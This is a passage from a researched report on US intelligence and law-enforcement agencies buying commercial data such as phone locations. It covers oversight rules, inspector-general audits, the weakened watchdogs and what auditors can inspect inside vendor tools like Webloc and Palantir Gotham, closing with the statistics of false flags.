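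The rules are also looser when the data stays with the vendor. An agency must keep sensitive CAI, including any extract from a vendor's platform, on a system that has passed a formal security authorisation, even if a contractor holds the data. For the vendor's own database, the agency must ensure suitable access restrictions only "to the greatest extent feasible". It must also consider that the vendor might see or reuse its search terms.

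Each agency reports its sensitive purchases once a year to a team at ODNI that includes its general counsel and civil liberties officer. For each purchase, the report must state the purpose, the nature and volume of the data, the source, the legal authority, who approved it, the safeguards, and which other agencies or foreign partners received the raw data. ODNI then informs Congress every year and the public every two years. An overseer would learn far more from these records than from a notice on a contracting website. But the reports need not include how many searches analysts ran or how many Americans they looked up. The public knows how often DIA searched its data on the locations of American phones only because the agency told a senator's office.

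### The first public report

ODNI declassified the policy's first public report on 15 September 2026, according to the U.S. Intelligence Community's official web page, *Commercially Available Information*. Sherman (2026), in *Where Is Federal Law Enforcement's Data-Buying Transparency?*, describes the report as short. It recaps the framework and gives new statistics on how much sensitive data the agencies buy, along with some of the uses and spending.

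Those statistics are an advance on 2022, when the panel was still urging the agencies to find out what they had, but they are hard to interpret. The count of sensitive purchases depends on how each agency reads "substantial" and "pattern of life". If the contact file and the Texas port data came from agencies that judged them non-sensitive, neither would have to appear. A fall in the total between this report and the next could mean that agencies bought less or that their lawyers had become more lenient. Readers could not tell which without knowing how many datasets the agencies assessed and declared non-sensitive, and the policy does not require agencies to count these.

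The spending figures are partial, and they are a poor guide to how intrusive a purchase is, because a cheap licence can give access to the records of millions of people. The report also covers only the intelligence community, so it leaves out ICE, CBP and other law-enforcement buyers. Sherman wants Congress to make them disclose their purchases too.

### How the Space Force applies the policy

The Space Force, whose intelligence branch is one of the 18 elements, is trying to turn the policy into working instructions. Its *Headquarters Space Force Guidance Memorandum on Proper Use of Commercially Available Information* (2026) took effect on 7 May and gave units nine months to adopt policies that comply. The deadline is therefore in February 2027, almost three years after ODNI's original framework.

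The guidance replaces ODNI's single distinction between sensitive and non-sensitive data with five levels. Each level adds safeguards to those of the level before.

| Level | Typical contents | Main safeguards added |
|---|---|---|
| Not US person information | Nothing about US persons | Legal and privacy review before purchase; entry in the intelligence community's data catalogue |
| Not sensitive | A negligible amount about US persons; published works; public records | Access limited by organisation; audits of searches; review every three years |
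| Moderately sensitive | A moderate amount about US persons; general location data | Limits on searches; yearly review; filtering where appropriate |
| Highly sensitive | A large amount about US persons; precise location data; demographic details | Access for named people only; legal and privacy review before sharing; masking where feasible |
| Extremely sensitive | Mainly about US persons; persistent location data; medical, financial or biometric data | Approval before each search |

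This guidance is stricter than ODNI's policy in some useful ways. It applies audits of searches even to data classed as "not sensitive", while ODNI offers them as one option for sensitive data. It also partly settles the two invented cases. A dataset counts as non-sensitive only if the information about Americans is negligible in both volume and percentage, so the buyer of the contact file could not rely solely on Americans making up half of one per cent of it. The Texas port data would be at least "highly sensitive", because it gives precise locations inside the United States. Officials could still disagree about whether those locations are "persistent" when the phone numbers change, and the answer would determine whether each search needs prior approval.

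The scheme's administration is weaker, because the people who want the data control much of the process, though a privacy officer may still object. Units in the field apply for access to sensitive data to their command's intelligence chief or, in some cases, to the head of the National Space Intelligence Center. The guidance acknowledges that the service has few civil liberties and privacy officers, and tells field commands to arrange their reviews through the headquarters intelligence staff, which also handles requests for waivers.

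The U.S. Space Force also requires staff to keep records of why they collected data and how they protected it, but only for one year after the intelligence requirement ends. ODNI reports to the public every two years, so staff could delete some of the underlying records before the relevant report appears. An inspector general who opened an inquiry later might find the contract but no record of the reasons for it.

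The Space Force wants its contracts for data held on a vendor's computers to stop the company from sharing or selling the military's search terms, or using them for anything except auditing. It also wants the right to inspect the company's cyber security. These instructions apply "to the greatest extent feasible" and "whenever possible", so a vendor whose product the service badly wants has room to refuse.

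### A shared buying portal

The 18 elements of the US intelligence community have mostly bought data separately, and sometimes two have paid for the same dataset without realising it. To fix this, ODNI has proposed the Intelligence Community Data Consortium, a web portal where analysts from all 18 could buy, search and analyse commercial data. The contract documents, which The Intercept obtained in 2025, mention phone locations, property records, biometric data and social media posts, as well as less personal material such as agricultural and supply-chain data. The portal would eventually let analysts process the data with large language models and "sentiment analysis" software, which tries to infer people's opinions.

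The idea for the portal began under the Biden administration as the "Data Co-Op". The main argument for it is that agencies would save money by no longer paying twice for the same data or paying for unused licences. ODNI's spokesperson said the office was ensuring that it upheld Americans' civil liberties, but did not answer when asked whether the portal would sell access to data on US citizens.

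A single portal could make oversight easier. An inspector general could examine one set of contracts and one set of search logs instead of 18, and ODNI would have the catalogue that the panel asked for. Much would depend on what the logs record. The documents say that usernames will not show which agency an analyst works for. This is a reasonable way to hide agencies' interests from a vendor, but overseers would need a separate key that links each username to a person and an agency.

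The plan would also let vendors help decide whether the data they sell is sensitive, a flaw that is harder to fix. Emile Ayoub of the Brennan Center, a legal think tank, told The Intercept that agencies might then buy sensitive information without sufficient safeguards. Vendors have an interest in calling their data less sensitive, because that makes it easier for agencies to buy. Although each agency remains responsible for its own compliance, existing policy lets it rely on another's assessments of privacy risk, so all 18 agencies in a shared marketplace could rely on the same lenient assessment.

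The documents also describe future access for agencies outside intelligence and defence. Ayoub worries that immigration investigators could use the portal to identify student protesters from their browsing and movements. ODNI's policy would not bind those investigators, so the portal's designers would have to write equivalent limits into its terms of use.

ODNI does not appear to have announced whether the portal has opened. According to MeriTalk's *ODNI Seeks Industry Input on Economic Security Data Platform*, ODNI is also exploring a cloud platform for economic-security data to support work on finance and supply chains, and expects to first deploy it in 2027–2028. The Consortium's documents also list economic security and supply chains as subjects, but ODNI has not publicly connected the two projects.

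### The November 2026 breach

Putting purchased data in one place also makes it a better target. On 24 November 2026 the *New York Times* reported that the CIA and ODNI had discovered an intrusion into an unclassified system for analysing open-source intelligence (intelligence from material that is publicly available or for sale). According to Xinhua's *Unclassified materials from CIA, intelligence office exposed in cyberattack* (2026), the newspaper reported that the breach exposed some unclassified information and noted that open-source material can include highly revealing data from vendors.

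It is not publicly known whether the intruders reached any purchased data. A source told Starks (2026, *Unclassified intel system hit by hackers, affecting CIA, ODNI*) that the exposure was limited and involved no classified information. Another person gave DiMolfetta (2026, *CIA, ODNI unclassified intelligence system hacked*) a similar account and said the disruption was over. Neither source addressed purchased data. The CIA declined to comment to Starks, and ODNI did not immediately respond.

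Ben Bernstein, an adviser at the security company Huntress, told Starks that systems of this kind take in paid data feeds and are hard to secure because they have to stay connected to the internet. He thought the analysts' searches would be more valuable to a foreign service than the data, because they reveal what the CIA is interested in and what it is missing. He was describing such systems in general, so his comments are not evidence of what the intruders took.

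The agencies should be able to find out whether the breached system held purchased data about Americans. ODNI's policy requires them to record what sensitive commercially available information they hold, where it came from, and whether they copied it or searched it at the vendor. If they kept those records properly, ODNI can compare them with the contents of the breached system and tell the intelligence committees what it finds.

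## What have inspectors general and other watchdogs found?

ODNI's policy mostly relies on agencies to control and record their own searches of purchased data. The best public evidence of how that can go wrong comes from DHS, where three law-enforcement agencies bought phone location data for years before the department had any rules for using it.

### Phone locations at Homeland Security

In October 2020, four senators, including Wyden, asked the DHS inspector general, Joseph Cuffari, to investigate CBP's purchases of Americans' phone locations. His auditors also examined ICE and the Secret Service, and he published their report, OIG-23-61, at the end of September 2023. They called the purchased records "commercial telemetry data", meaning locations and device identifiers that phone apps collect and brokers resell.

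The auditors compared the purchases with DHS's privacy policies and the E-Government Act of 2002, which both require an agency to have an approved privacy impact assessment before it buys certain technology that handles personal information. In this normally public document, the agency explains what data it will hold, why it needs the data, who will see it and how it will be protected. CBP, ICE and the Secret Service all bought the data without first getting this approval. The auditors blamed both weak controls inside the three agencies and the DHS Privacy Office's failure to follow or enforce its own guidance. The Privacy Office's failure is more worrying, because privacy officers are among the few overseers who can expect to see a purchase before an agency makes it.

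ICE officials had argued that the data was "anonymized" and so did not count as personally identifiable information, according to a letter to Cuffari from the Office of Senator Ron Wyden (2026). The letter also says auditors had found that employees shared accounts and passwords, that supervisors did not request or review the audit logs, and that one DHS employee used the data to track coworkers.

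When staff share a password, the audit log shows which account ran a search but not which person. Nobody was checking the logs, and a check might not have identified who misused the data. One known case of misuse is therefore weak evidence of how often it happened.

The auditors found that the three agencies violated the E-Government Act, so Wyden and his colleagues are right that the report found a violation of federal law. The auditors did not decide whether the purchases were searches under the Fourth Amendment. An agency that completed its assessment first could buy the same data without repeating the violation.

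### What became of the recommendations

Cuffari made eight recommendations. He asked CBP (recommendation 1) and ICE (recommendation 3) to stop using the data until the required assessments were complete, and he asked DHS to write a policy for the whole department (recommendation 8).

CBP stopped buying commercial telemetry data in September 2023. In August 2024 it published an assessment of the programme covering December 2018 to 19 September 2023. According to the tracking page *CBP's retrospective commercial telemetry assessment*, CBP wrote that it had stopped collecting new data from vendors, that it still used the data it had kept, and that any new collection would need a new assessment. Oversight.gov, the inspectors general's public tracker, now lists the recommendation as closed but gives no reasons.

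CBP wrote that it had used only platforms whose suppliers had verified that people consented to the sale of their locations. That assurance now looks doubtful. In January 2025 the FTC finalised an order against Venntel, a broker that had supplied both CBP and ICE, after finding that it sold location data collected without consent. A privacy assessment is the buyer's own description of a product, so if the vendor has misled the buyer about where the data came from, the assessment repeats the error.

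ICE at first refused to stop using the data, saying it produced leads that its investigators would otherwise miss. A spokesperson later told FedScoop that the agency no longer used it. Poulson, who writes about surveillance contracts, had already questioned ICE's "commercial data pause" within days of the audit, pointing to a contracting irregularity that the auditors had not mentioned.

Whatever its extent, the pause was over by 2025, when ICE bought a product that searches billions of daily location records from hundreds of millions of phones, according to ICE documents reported in 404 Media's *ICE to Buy Tool that Tracks Locations of Hundreds of Millions*. ICE preferred it to competing products because it searched both locations and social media. The public spending record does not name Webloc, Penlink's location product. It shows $2,284,750 committed to Penlink for licences running from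 25 September 2025 to 24 September 2026, according to the tracking page *ICE's Cobweb and Tangles license award*.

Oversight.gov still lists as open the recommendation that ICE stop until its assessments are approved. The call for a department-wide policy was also open on 9 September 2026, three years after the audit, according to the tracking page *DHS telemetry audit and the policy recommendation that remains open*. DHS had set up a working group on commercial data in 2022. The "open" label does not prove that DHS has done nothing, since the tracker gives no history of the work and some of its other entries do not match the original report. But according to Wyden's letter, Cuffari's office had recently confirmed that the policy recommendation was open.

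### The request for a second investigation

Wyden and about 70 other members of Congress sent that letter on 3 March 2026 to ask Cuffari to investigate again. They wanted to know:

- whether DHS agencies are buying location data that brokers obtained illegally;
- whether the agencies have used it against people engaged in constitutionally protected activity, such as protesting against ICE or monitoring its operations;
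- whether anyone audits employees' searches, and what the audits have found;
- why DHS still has no policy.

Wyden's staff asked ICE for a briefing soon after the press revealed the Penlink contract. ICE scheduled one for 10 February 2026, then cancelled it the day before without explanation, so the lawmakers relied on press reports and contracting papers for their account of the purchase.

Cuffari does not appear to have announced a second investigation. His handling of another request suggests the lawmakers may wait a long time for an answer. On 6 April 2026, 36 members asked him to review ICE's online system for locating detainees. He replied on 31 August that the request raised important questions but that he had no work under way on it, according to the Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026). The lawmakers wrote again in November.

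Inspectors general cannot take up every request, and good audits are slow, which is a particular problem when agencies can change vendors. The first investigation took almost three years, longer than many software licences last. By the time Cuffari reported, CBP was about to stop buying. ICE could resume with a different vendor two years later, and the auditors' evidence did not cover the new product.

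### Why one agency gave up Webloc

The Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives (ATF), not ICE, cancelled its Webloc contract in June 2026. ATF enforces federal gun laws and is not an intelligence agency. No inspector general was publicly involved. The pressure came from Representative Michael Cloud, a Texas Republican who asked about location data at a hearing in May, and from Senator Ron Wyden, whose office followed up immediately.

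At the hearing, ATF's director, Robert Cekada, acknowledged that the bureau had bought access to the data. He said it had not used the tool in a criminal case because it had no policy for doing so. According to Biometric Update's *ATF drops AdTech surveillance tool as ICE eyes commercial location data*, he told the two lawmakers' staff on 12 June that ATF had run 341 searches. Of these, 55 were for training and demonstrations, 64 related to violent crime, and 222 were tied to active ATF case numbers.

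The 222 searches on active cases are hard to reconcile with the director's testimony. He may have meant that prosecutors had not used the results as evidence in court, but ATF has not explained. The public knows the number only because Cloud and Wyden pressed for it.

ATF told the Associated Press that the programme was a pilot and that Webloc "does not meet our needs". Cloud and Wyden credit their own objections for the cancellation. *ATF cancels phone tracking contract after lawmakers raise concerns* (Tau and Durkin Richer, 2026) also reports an episode that may have mattered more to ATF. In an investigation of suspected arson at a defence contractor's site, a prosecutor and a judge raised concerns about the Webloc data, and the agency then had to get a court order for phone-tower records from the carriers. ATF builds criminal cases, so it has limited use for a tool whose results may not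 hold up in court. Its explanation is therefore compatible with the lawmakers'. Intelligence agencies seldom have to present their evidence to a judge and would feel much less of this pressure.

The lawmakers say that on 18 June, six days after the briefing, ATF told them of its decision and promised to check its other vendors' products for data from the advertising industry. It is not publicly known whether ATF has finished that check. Wyden said that Americans' privacy should not depend on "ad hoc congressional interventions". Penlink still sells to ICE and the military, and the FBI also buys commercial location data.

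### A warning from the tax inspectors

A 2021 review by the Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration is a rare case of a watchdog directly addressing the constitutional question. The criminal investigation arm of the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) subscribed to Venntel's database in 2017 and 2018. Investigators searched it for suspects' phones, found none, and let the subscription lapse. They did not seek warrants, reasoning that the phones' owners had chosen to share their locations with apps.

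Senators Wyden and Warren asked for a review of the IRS's purchases of phone location data. The inspector general who oversees the IRS replied in February 2021 with a letter instead of a full audit with numbered recommendations. He noted that the Supreme Court in *Carpenter* had rejected the argument that phone users choose to share their location, and warned that courts might apply the same reasoning to location data that marketers sell. *Chatrie* has since strengthened that view, but the letter did not bind agencies outside the IRS. DHS agencies were buying from the same supplier at the time, and CBP continued to buy such data until 2023.

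### Face searches that agencies did not count

An agency may not know that its staff are searching data on outside computers. For a June 2021 report on face recognition, GAO surveyed 42 federal agencies that employ law-enforcement officers. Fourteen used the technology in criminal investigations and relied at least partly on systems that belonged to states, cities or private companies. Thirteen of the 14, including the FBI, CBP and the Secret Service, did not track which outside systems their employees used.

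Officials at one agency told GAO that their staff did not use outside facial recognition systems, then polled the staff and learned that employees had run more than 1,000 searches on one. The officials presumably had not known about the searches, because an employee with a web browser and a trial account could search a company's face database without a contract, an approval or an entry in any federal log.

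GAO recommended that each of the 13 agencies track the outside systems its staff use and then assess the risks, such as inaccuracy and breaches of privacy. Twelve agencies accepted both recommendations, and the Postal Service accepted one and part of the other.

In September 2023 GAO reported on seven agencies in the Justice Department and DHS that used commercial or non-profit face recognition services, among them Clearview AI, which matches photographs against billions of images copied from the web. All seven began using the services without requiring training. The six with usable figures ran about 60,000 searches while they had no training requirement. At the FBI, only 10 of the 196 people who had used one such service had completed the training the bureau offered.

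Those findings are now three and five years old, and the FBI has acted on the subject since the first. It issued a directive on buying, tracking and evaluating face recognition in August 2022 and another on its use in December 2023. In March 2024 it asked its divisions to report every system that analyses images, including services that supply commercially available information (CAI). No watchdog has publicly tested whether staff now follow the directives.

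### AI that the FBI may not know it has

*Audit of the DEA's and FBI's Efforts to Integrate Artificial Intelligence* (2024), by the Justice Department's Office of the Inspector General, is the fullest public audit of AI at a US intelligence agency. It covered December 2022 to September 2024. The auditors interviewed officials and read policies but did not test any AI product.

FBI staff told watchdogs that vendors of most commercial AI products do not disclose enough about the products' components. A vendor may add AI to a product the bureau already uses without saying so. The bureau can be certain only if it receives a "software bill of materials", a list of a program's components, which vendors rarely supply. FBI employees could therefore use AI without knowing it and without the bureau having reviewed it. An FBI official was also concerned that vendors are not required to have the models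 in their products independently tested for accuracy.

The FBI's AI Ethics Council, created in 2021, votes on each proposed use of AI after the research stage. It approved 20 uses between January 2022 and July 2024, taking 40 days on average. By July 2024 another 17 had been waiting an average of 173 days, including one that had waited 302. The council had paused most reviews during 2024 while the White House rewrote its guidance, and had approved only one use that year. AI on national security systems had been exempt from the council's review until the FBI changed that policy in anticipation of a presidential memorandum in October 2024.

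This backlog gives FBI staff a reason to prefer products with undeclared AI. The auditors did not accuse anyone of doing so, but they expected the backlog to grow.

None of the audit's five recommendations deals with hidden AI. Four asked both agencies to finish assessing their AI needs and to send Congress a report that had been due in June 2023. The fifth asked the FBI to delegate authority for a flexible kind of research agreement. The omission stems from the audit's mandate. Congress had ordered the audit in a law meant to speed up the adoption of AI, and asked the auditors to identify barriers. They therefore classed vendors' secrecy as a barrier to buying AI, alongside low pay and old computers, rather than as a failure of control.

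Both agencies produced drafts of the overdue report while the audit was under way. The Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA), whose small intelligence office was the audit's other subject, delegated the research authority that November. Ten of the 15 legal requirements that the auditors checked, including one for a policy on buying commercial software, could not move forward until ODNI acted.

The DEA office used only one AI tool, which sorts and summarises foreign reporting on drugs. Another intelligence agency had developed and vetted it. Small offices will often have to rely on larger agencies in this way, and an error in a larger agency's vetting then affects every office that relies on it.

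The audit is two years old, and the FBI doubled its AI applications in 2025, according to FEDagent's *DOJ Expands AI Use for Law Enforcement, FBI Doubles AI Applications*. The Justice Department listed 315 entries in that year's AI inventory and acknowledged leaving some information out. Biometric Update reviewed the FBI entries that the government classes as high-impact and found that all but one appear to run on vendors' platforms. Some of those entries give a generic label instead of the vendor's name, so outside readers cannot connect those systems to a contract or to a known problem with the same product at another agency.

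### What the privacy board could publish about the FBI

In November 2025 the PCLOB released a staff report on how the FBI uses open-source information in counterterrorism. The board had begun the work in 2017.

The most quoted finding is that the FBI does not buy "continuous or 'real time' location data from any phone, internet, or electronic service provider", in the words of the PCLOB's summary. That wording does not cover most of the trade, in which brokers rather than phone companies sell records of past locations. As The Record pointed out, the PCLOB's staff did not write that the FBI buys no location data, and the bureau uses Babel Street, a company that sells records of where people have been.

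FBI Director Kash Patel told the Senate in 2026 that the bureau buys commercially available information (CAI). He said the purchases are consistent with the Constitution and the Electronic Communications Privacy Act and have produced "some valuable intelligence", but he did not say how many Americans' records were involved.

The board's staff also reported that the FBI applies extra safeguards to three tools that can analyse sensitive material such as faces and social media posts. The FBI let them publish significant parts of its internal policies, which they believed was the first official disclosure of its kind. But it withheld details of its use of Clearview AI, Babel Street and ZeroFox, which monitors social media for threats. Biometric Update's *How commercial surveillance tools became essential to FBI investigations* describes these three products as central to the bureau's open-source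 work, so readers lack the details they would most want when judging the safeguards.

The report also covers only counterterrorism, because the board's remit is limited. The FBI may use the same products in its criminal and counter-intelligence work.

### Where nothing is public

The law that produced the FBI audit required every inspector general in the intelligence community to complete a similar audit by December 2024. Three of these audits are public, all from civilian departments. DOE OIG's *Progress Is Needed to Support the Department of Energy's Integration* (2024) found that the department needed to make progress on integrating AI into its intelligence work. Treasury OIG's *OIA Does Not Have Artificial Intelligence Capabilities and Faces Barriers* (2025) found that the Treasury's intelligence office had no AI. The third, the FBI audit, is the only one that covers commercial products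 in much detail.

The inspectors general of the Pentagon and the NSA announced in August 2021 that they would jointly evaluate how the NSA was building AI into its interception work (NSA OIG, *DoD IG and NSA IG Announce a Joint Evaluation*, 2021). DIA's inspector general announced an audit of that agency's AI in September 2023 (DIA OIG, *Announcement of the Audit of DIA's Efforts*, 2023). No findings from either review appear to have been published. In November 2024, the Pentagon's inspector general reported that the department's central AI office was behind schedule with its work on AI governance (summarised in DoD OIG, *Evaluation of the Effectiveness of the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office's*, 2024), but that evaluation concerned the department in general rather than intelligence analysis.

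The gap is wider for purchased data. None of the inspectors general for the NSA, the CIA, the Pentagon or the intelligence community as a whole appears to have published a review of such data. Most of what the public knows about purchases by the DIA and the NSA comes from the agencies' own answers to a senator.

Classified reviews may well exist, and the intelligence committees could read them. Because none are public, outsiders have to judge the intelligence agencies largely by what watchdogs found at CBP and ICE, which had weaker rules and a different job. The lack of public reviews is not a sign of misuse.

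### The watchdogs in 2026

On 24 January 2025, four days after his inauguration, President Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general. One was Robert Storch, the Pentagon's inspector general, who had announced an evaluation of the department's AI office two months earlier. The law requires the president to give Congress 30 days' notice and detailed reasons, and Trump gave neither. In September 2025 a federal judge ruled that the dismissals were unlawful but declined to reinstate the eight officials who had sued.

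Cuffari kept his post at DHS, and his office still publishes reports that embarrass the department. In August 2026 it found that inadequate technology, on which ICE had spent millions, had hampered the agency's investigators (Wilkinson, 2026, *'Atrocious' tech hurt ICE investigation branch efforts to counter fentanyl influx*). So the dismissals have not silenced the office that matters most for this subject. It is harder to tell whether they have made inspectors general more cautious about what they investigate, because there is no record of reviews that were never opened.

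Another weakness is that the public may see only a summary of a watchdog's findings. In early 2025 Cuffari told lawmakers that he was auditing the Transportation Security Administration's use of face recognition on air passengers, as they had asked. By October 2026 the public had only a summary of the findings. *DHS Inspector General Finds That TSA is Not Properly Safeguarding Passenger Facial* (Cope and Ladun, 2026) draws on that summary to argue that the agency does not protect the data properly. A summary can show that a problem exists, but outside experts need the audit's method and numbers to judge how serious it is.

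In March 2025, DHS also dismissed nearly all the staff of its Office for Civil Rights and Civil Liberties, which investigated complaints about the department's conduct. That October, the White House budget office withheld money from the council that serves all the inspectors general, and Oversight.gov went offline for several weeks. The site is the public's only easy way to see that the recommendations from 2023 are still open.

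The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board (PCLOB) is in the worst condition of the watchdogs. Trump removed its three Democratic members in early 2025, which left one Republican, Beth Williams, and no quorum. A federal judge ruled for two of the dismissed members in May, but an appeals court suspended the ruling in July. Williams was still speaking publicly as a board member in April 2026, according to PCLOB's *Events and Press*.

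Besides the FBI report, the board's staff have published a study of surveillance under Section 702 of FISA, which lets the government collect foreigners' communications from American companies without individual warrants. It came out just before Congress had to decide in April 2026 whether to renew the programme. The PCLOB (2026) presents the study as the work of its staff, whereas the board's members adopted its 2014 and 2023 reports on the programme. Members could publish their disagreements in those reports, and in 2023 they disagreed over whether the government should need a court's approval to search the collected communications for information about Americans. The 2026 study is favourable to the programme, and the board had no Democratic member to sign it or dissent from it.

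The missing quorum also limits oversight of vendors, because the staff cannot ask the Attorney General for a subpoena without the board's members. If only Babel Street or Clearview AI could answer a question in a future staff inquiry, the staff would depend on the company's voluntary cooperation.

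## What can an auditor see inside a vendor's analytic system?

An inspector general who obtains a vendor's records by contract or subpoena still has to work out how the system turned them into a finding about a particular person. A fusion platform produces a finding in several steps, and an error in one step is hard to spot by looking at the next. The Ohio phone in the shipyard search is a useful example because public documents on two real products describe most of the steps.

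One example is Webloc, the Penlink location tool that ATF gave up in June 2026. *Uncovering Webloc* (Christl, Perry and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, reconstructs the tool's design from leaked and public documents. These include a reseller's proposal to El Salvador's police and a contract document from the US Navy's intelligence agency. Most date from 2021 to 2023, so details may have changed.

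Intelligence agencies use Gotham, a platform from the data-analysis company Palantir. The best-documented version is FALCON, which ICE built on Gotham to search several large databases at once, according to The Intercept's *Palantir Enables Immigration Agents to Access Information From the CIA* (2017).

### Where the data came from

The Ohio phone's location came from tracking software inside an app or from an advertising auction. Webloc attaches each location to the phone's advertising ID. According to the El Salvador proposal, Webloc covered 500 million devices in 2021 and refreshed its records every four to 24 hours.

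Some of those locations are wrong. The advertising industry accepts that much of its location data is inaccurate, and when a phone's GPS position is unavailable, brokers estimate its city from its internet address. Christl and colleagues point out that errors matter little to an agency tracking a known device, as long as that device is in the data. They matter much more when the search starts from a place, as the shipyard search did, because a wrong location can make someone who was never there a suspect.

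A Vietnamese specification for Webloc lists the fields that a customer can export, including an accuracy figure, a connection type and a "source". If the agency saved those fields, an auditor could check how precisely the system had located the Ohio phone. If the analyst saved only a picture of the map, the auditor would have to ask Penlink. The "source" field may show only whether a location came from GPS or Wi-Fi. Penlink's suppliers would hold the name of the app and any evidence that its users consented.

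Agencies also load their own data. In its public notice on FALCON, DHS distinguished routine feeds, which come from other government systems, from ad hoc ones. To add ad hoc data, an ICE user creates a project, names it, enters a case number if there is one, and uploads records, according to DHS's *Privacy Impact Assessment* (2018) for the system. An uploaded spreadsheet might be out of date, or might come from a purchase that no lawyer reviewed. The upload entry, with the user's name, the date and the original file, would reveal either problem, and the agency should hold that entry. Palantir's (2024) white paper on privacy describes another tool, which traces each dataset from its arrival to the applications that use it.

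### Whose phone it is

The next step is entity resolution, or deciding whose records these are. Webloc relies heavily on location for this. Its heat map shows where a device usually is by day and by night, and according to the El Salvador proposal, analysts can safely deduce a home and a workplace from it. Police in Tucson, Arizona, used Webloc to find the flat and workplace of a man and his partner. Wi-Fi network names also help, because people often put their surnames in them.

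These deductions can easily go wrong. Four people may live in the Ohio house, or the phone may belong to a lodger. If the analyst looks up the address in a people-search product such as CLEAR and gets the owner's name, the platform may merge the owner's records with the phone's. Every later step would then treat the visit to the shipyard as the owner's.

To catch a wrong match, an auditor would need to see which details matched, which other candidates the software compared and the confidence level it assigned. Thomson Reuters would have its own matching rules for CLEAR, and the agency would see only the result. Palantir's platforms do much of the joining in an "ontology", the company's term for a layer that turns rows in separate tables into objects users recognise, such as equipment or transactions. Each customer has its own installation, so an auditor can ask the agency how its rows are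 mapped to objects.

DHS's *Privacy Impact Assessment* for RAVEn, an ICE analytics system, describes a tool that ICE's Innovation Lab was training to pick out people, phone numbers and addresses in investigators' reports and link them. Such a tool might link a witness's phone number to a suspect. An auditor could detect this if the tool recorded which sentence each link came from. ICE should also have the training data, since it was training the tool on its own reports. A buyer of a finished commercial model seldom gets that data.

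### Who travels with whom

An analyst using Webloc can list every device that appeared inside a boundary, or find devices that appeared in two or more places during a chosen period. One screen in the El Salvador proposal shows 1,433 location records from parts of Italy and Romania and singles out two devices recorded in both countries. Release notes from September 2022 describe a tool called "Cross Analysis - Connections", which suggests relationships between people based on where their devices have been.

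A tool like this could link the Ohio phone to the shipyard's managers, but visiting the same places is weak evidence of a relationship. Anyone who eats at the canteen beside the yard will share a location with the managers. App data also has gaps, so two people who meet every week may never appear together in it.

Chance matches add to the problem. The shipyard search returned about 200 devices, or 19,900 possible pairs. If two unrelated devices had a one-in-a-thousand chance of appearing to travel together, the search would produce about 20 false pairs.

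An auditor therefore needs the settings that produced the link: how close two devices had to be, for how long and how often, and how many pairs the software compared. FALCON users can save their searches and charts inside a project, so ICE would have them. With Webloc, the settings may exist only on Penlink's servers. Rerunning the search might not reproduce the result, because new records keep arriving and the product offers only about three years of history. To reproduce it, the agency would need a copy of the data as it stood on the day of the search.

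### The score and the summary

ELITE, another Palantir tool at ICE, is a rare public example of scoring. It maps people whom ICE may deport, opens a dossier on each and gives a "confidence score" for the person's address, according to 404 Media's *Here is the User Guide for ELITE*. Fortune (2026) reported that the data comes from government sources, including Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes.

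404 Media reported that ICE used ELITE to decide which neighbourhoods to raid. In a letter to the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, Palantir (2026) replied that the tool finds the likely addresses of specific people, such as those with final removal orders, and does not look for places where many possible detainees live. ICE's search logs could settle much of this dispute, because they should show whether each search was for a name or an area.

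An officer who sees a score of 90 may assume there is a 90 per cent chance of finding the person at that address. That assumption is justified only if somebody has checked that about nine in ten addresses with that score were correct. The agency knows what its officers found at each address, but the vendor may be the only one who knows how the software computes the score. An auditor needs both pieces of information, as well as which version of the formula was in use at the time.

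The newest step is a written summary. Penlink now sells CoAnalyst, an investigation product with generative AI, and Palantir offers an AI platform alongside Gotham. If a language model wrote up the Ohio phone, it might turn "a device within a kilometre of the yard" into "an American who visited the yard", or drop "probable" before "associate", and the reader of the finished report would have no way to notice.

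An auditor could find the change by comparing the model's unedited text with the records it received. The auditor would need the instructions given to the model, the records, the output and the model's version. The agency can keep all of these if the model runs on its own network, but if it runs on the vendor's, the agency may have only what the analyst happened to save.

### When one flag in a hundred is right

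A system can also mislead when every step works as the vendor promised. Suppose an agency screens 10 million people, 100 of whom are real targets. Its model catches 99 per cent of the targets and wrongly flags only 0.1 per cent of everyone else. The model flags 99 targets and about 10,000 other people, so slightly less than one flag in a hundred is correct.

The vendor could truthfully advertise this model as 99.9 per cent accurate, because it classifies 99.9 per cent of the 10 million people correctly. But a program that never flagged anybody would be 99.999 per cent accurate.

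The flags are still useful. A flagged person has about a 1 in 100 chance of being a target, roughly a thousand times the 1 in 100,000 chance for a random member of the 10 million. Checking all 10,100 flags at ten minutes each would take one analyst about a year, which may be worth it, but putting everyone flagged on a watchlist would be indefensible.

The same model's flags would be right much more often in a smaller group with a higher share of targets. If investigators had already narrowed the search to 10,000 people, 50 of them targets, the model would catch 49 or 50 and wrongly flag about ten others. About five flags in six would be right. A vendor that tested its model on a group like this could report excellent results that would not carry over to the 10 million.

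An auditor would need these figures from the vendor:

- the share of real targets that the model catches;
- the share of other people that it wrongly flags;
- the threshold at which the vendor measured both, because a lower threshold catches more targets and flags more innocent people;
- how many people were in the test, who they were, and how the vendor knew which were targets.

The size of a vendor's test limits what it can show about the false-flag rate. If a vendor tries its model on 3,000 people who are not targets and gets no false flags, an auditor can be 95 per cent confident only that the rate is below about 0.1 per cent. A rate of 0.1 per cent produced the 10,000 false flags in the example. For half the flags to be right, the rate would have to be about 1 in 100,000, and showing that would take a test on about 300,000 non-targets with no false flags.

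The agency has the remaining figures: how many people it screened, how many the model flagged, and what investigators later learned about those flagged. The true number of targets is usually unknown, but an agency that records the outcome of each flag can at least calculate how many flags were correct.

### Why the figures are hard to get

GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026) examined how federal agencies buy AI. GAO reviewed 13 purchases in depth at the Pentagon, DHS, the Department of Veterans Affairs and the General Services Administration, which buys for the whole government, and also interviewed officials at the Commerce Department. Only one of the purchases, Maven, belongs to an intelligence agency. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA) uses it to pick out potential targets in imagery for people to assess. The sample cannot represent the whole government,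 but officials at all five agencies described the same difficulties.

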